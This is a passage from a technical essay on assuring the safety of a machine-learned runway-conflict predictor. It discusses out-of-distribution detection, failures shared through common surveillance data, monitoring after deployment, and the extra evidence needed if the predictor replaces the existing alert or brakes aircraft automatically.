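Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* and warn against treating unfamiliar inputs as unsafe and familiar ones as safe. The LARD results are also evidence against both assumptions. At the airport, a helicopter crossing the runway might be outside the ODD, while a seldom-used runway configuration is inside it but rare in the training data. An OOD detector could flag both, but it would probably miss an everyday crossing that the predictor always gets wrong, because nothing about that crossing is unusual. OOD detection therefore supports the premise about departures from the ODD but cannot replace a limit on error inside it.

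Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a maximum rate of false detections at a given rate of correct ones. For the airport, the developer could require the detector to flag 95% of scenes with a closed taxiway or a sudden jump in a track's position, and no more than 1% of normal scenes. Meeting these figures would not show that the alert is safe, because the 5% that the detector misses might include the most dangerous scenes.

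A more basic objection is that a detector examines only the data it receives. If surveillance has no track of a fire truck, the data show a clear runway, which looks normal. No improvement to the detector can solve this, but comparing the data with a second source can. For example, a radar echo beside the runway that matches no track is a sign that something is missing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that components report "unknown" in such cases instead of passing on a doubtful answer. The tower display could then mark the alert as unavailable for that runway.

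The alert may be unavailable just when the risk is highest. Fortune (2026) reported that traffic was unusually heavy and another aircraft had an emergency before the LaGuardia collision. If half of all conflicts occur during the 1% of the time when conditions are unusual, a predictor that switches itself off in those conditions is available 99% of the time but covers only half of the conflicts. This does not undermine the claim that the predictor adds no risk, provided that controllers notice it is off, but the developer should report availability during unusual periods separately.

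### A fallback that uses the same data

When the predictor fails or switches itself off, the airport relies on its existing alert, its runway lights and people keeping watch. The sixth premise is that these still work in the situations the predictor can't handle.

Shared surveillance data are the main threat to this premise. Gertz (2007) reports that false tracks and sudden jumps in position made the runway status lights show the wrong signal during tests at Dallas/Fort Worth. A predictor using the same data would have based its forecasts on false positions. At LaGuardia, a predictor that received only ASDE-X tracks would have had no reliable track of the truck, so it would probably have failed to alert, as the existing system did.

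A small calculation shows how much protection is lost. Assume that the predictor and the existing alert each miss one conflict in ten. If their misses are independent, both miss the same conflict one time in 100. Now assume that half of each system's misses come from a shared surveillance fault, which affects 5% of conflicts. In the other 95%, each system has to miss 5.3% to keep its total at 10%. The chance that both miss is then

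0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053,

or about one in 19. Nearly all of this comes from the shared fault, so making the predictor better at forecasting would hardly reduce it.

Two systems can share a data feed and still fail separately if they use different parts of it. The red runway entrance lights at LaGuardia were on until about three seconds before the collision, although the alert never sounded. Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia’s Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026) reports that the lights are designed to go out two to three seconds before the aircraft reaches each crossing. They probably worked because they responded to the landing jet, whereas the alert also needed a track of the truck. The truck drove past the lights, so a fallback that works as designed may still not prevent a collision.

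The Runway Sign Classifier shows both the value and the limits of adding a second model. Its two networks have different designs, and different people implemented them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different simulators. A monitor passes on a sign only if both networks identify the same sign and their boxes overlap by at least 32% of the area they cover together. This reduces the chance that one programming mistake or a gap in one dataset produces a wrong answer. But both networks receive the same camera image, so glare or a dirty lens can cause errors in both at once. Dmitriev and colleagues set the 32% threshold so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. They do not report how many wrong answers the monitor catches, and a safety argument based on the networks' independence depends on that figure.

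A second predictor from another team would have the same weakness if it used the same tracks. The developer would do better to add a source that does not depend on transponders, such as cameras at the runway entrances, and test the whole system with each source switched off in turn. Haze or darkness would affect the cameras, but probably not at the same times as when a transponder is missing.

People can also fail together. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, lists three contributing factors at Haneda: the Coast Guard crew believed they had clearance to enter the runway, the controllers did not notice the aircraft there, and the A350's crew did not see it until just before the collision. The collision happened 40 minutes after the end of twilight, and darkness may have made the Coast Guard aircraft harder to see from both the tower and the A350. An assurance case that treated the controllers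 and the landing crew as independent safeguards would have understated the risk that evening.

### Finding changes and acting on them

For the seventh premise, the airport would log every alert, record whether the conflict was real, and name someone with the authority to switch the predictor off. A rise in false alerts would soon be visible. If the predictor normally raises seven false alerts a week, a week with 14 is unusual enough to investigate.

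A rise in missed conflicts could go unnoticed for decades. If the share of misses doubled from 10% to 20%, an airport with one conflict a year would see on average one extra miss every ten years. The airport therefore has to watch quantities that change sooner, such as how often tracks disappear near a runway, or whether the predicted probabilities of crossing a hold line still match how often aircraft cross. These measures can reveal a problem with the data or the forecasts, but their link to missed conflicts is an assumption.

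The airport knows about some changes in advance. The FAA's procedures require towers to ask for help with new surveillance maps 30 to 45 days before construction that affects the maps. The same notice could trigger a test of the predictor on the new layout. Hodge and colleagues add that a shift in the data may require updating the assurance case as well as the model and its OOD detector, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

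Acting on a known problem may be harder than finding it. In May 2025, ten months before the LaGuardia collision, the FAA urged airports with advanced surface surveillance to fit transponders to their vehicles, but the fire truck in the collision still had none. LaGuardia's emergency vehicles received them only after the accident. At Haneda, the conflict warning had been in service since fiscal 2010, and controllers had long known that it gave needless warnings. A stronger assurance case would attach a deadline and an automatic consequence to each finding, for example that the alert is switched off if false alerts exceed two a day for a week. Switching the predictor off does little harm as long as controllers have not come to depend on it, because the rest of the tower's equipment keeps running.

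### Replacing the existing alert or commanding the aircraft

If the airport removes its existing alert and relies on the predictor, the top claim must change to say that the predictor misses no more conflicts than the alert it replaces. In the example above, one conflict in 19 gets no warning when both systems run on shared data, compared with one in ten when the predictor runs alone. The 29 conflicts that were optional evidence under the modest claim become essential, and if too few real ones are available, the case would rely heavily on simulated or time-shifted conflicts. Switching the predictor off is also no longer an easy response to a problem, unless the airport keeps the old alert ready for use.

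The required rigour also depends on what the sign classifier does. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel introduced several variants. One that only shows signs to the pilot needs level D, one that warns of a missed holding point or brakes automatically needs level C, and one that supports fully autonomous taxiing needs level B or A. In the 2023 study, the level C version met 14 of the 23 additional software objectives directly and four through tests of the networks rather than the finished software. The study used the pair of networks and the monitor to justify the remaining five, which include tracing the software to its requirements. It therefore offers a route to level C for this kind of system, though no authority approved the one it describes. The study left the autonomous version to future work, and EASA does not yet accept learned airborne systems above level C.

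If a predictor controls the aircraft directly, each false alert causes an unnecessary manoeuvre. Suppose one in ten real conflicts would end in a collision without the system, which at this airport means one collision every ten years. At the original false-alert rate, automatic braking would stop aircraft unnecessarily 3,650 times in that period. If one of those stops caused an equally serious accident, the system would have no net safety benefit, even if it prevented every collision.

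Durand and colleagues limit this kind of danger in their landing system by keeping the learned detector away from the controls and using conventional software to bound and monitor its output. A similar software layer at the airport could let the predictor stop an aircraft only at taxi speed and before the hold line, where an unnecessary stop usually causes no more than a delay. Beyond the line, the same command could leave the aircraft stopped on the runway in front of the next arrival.
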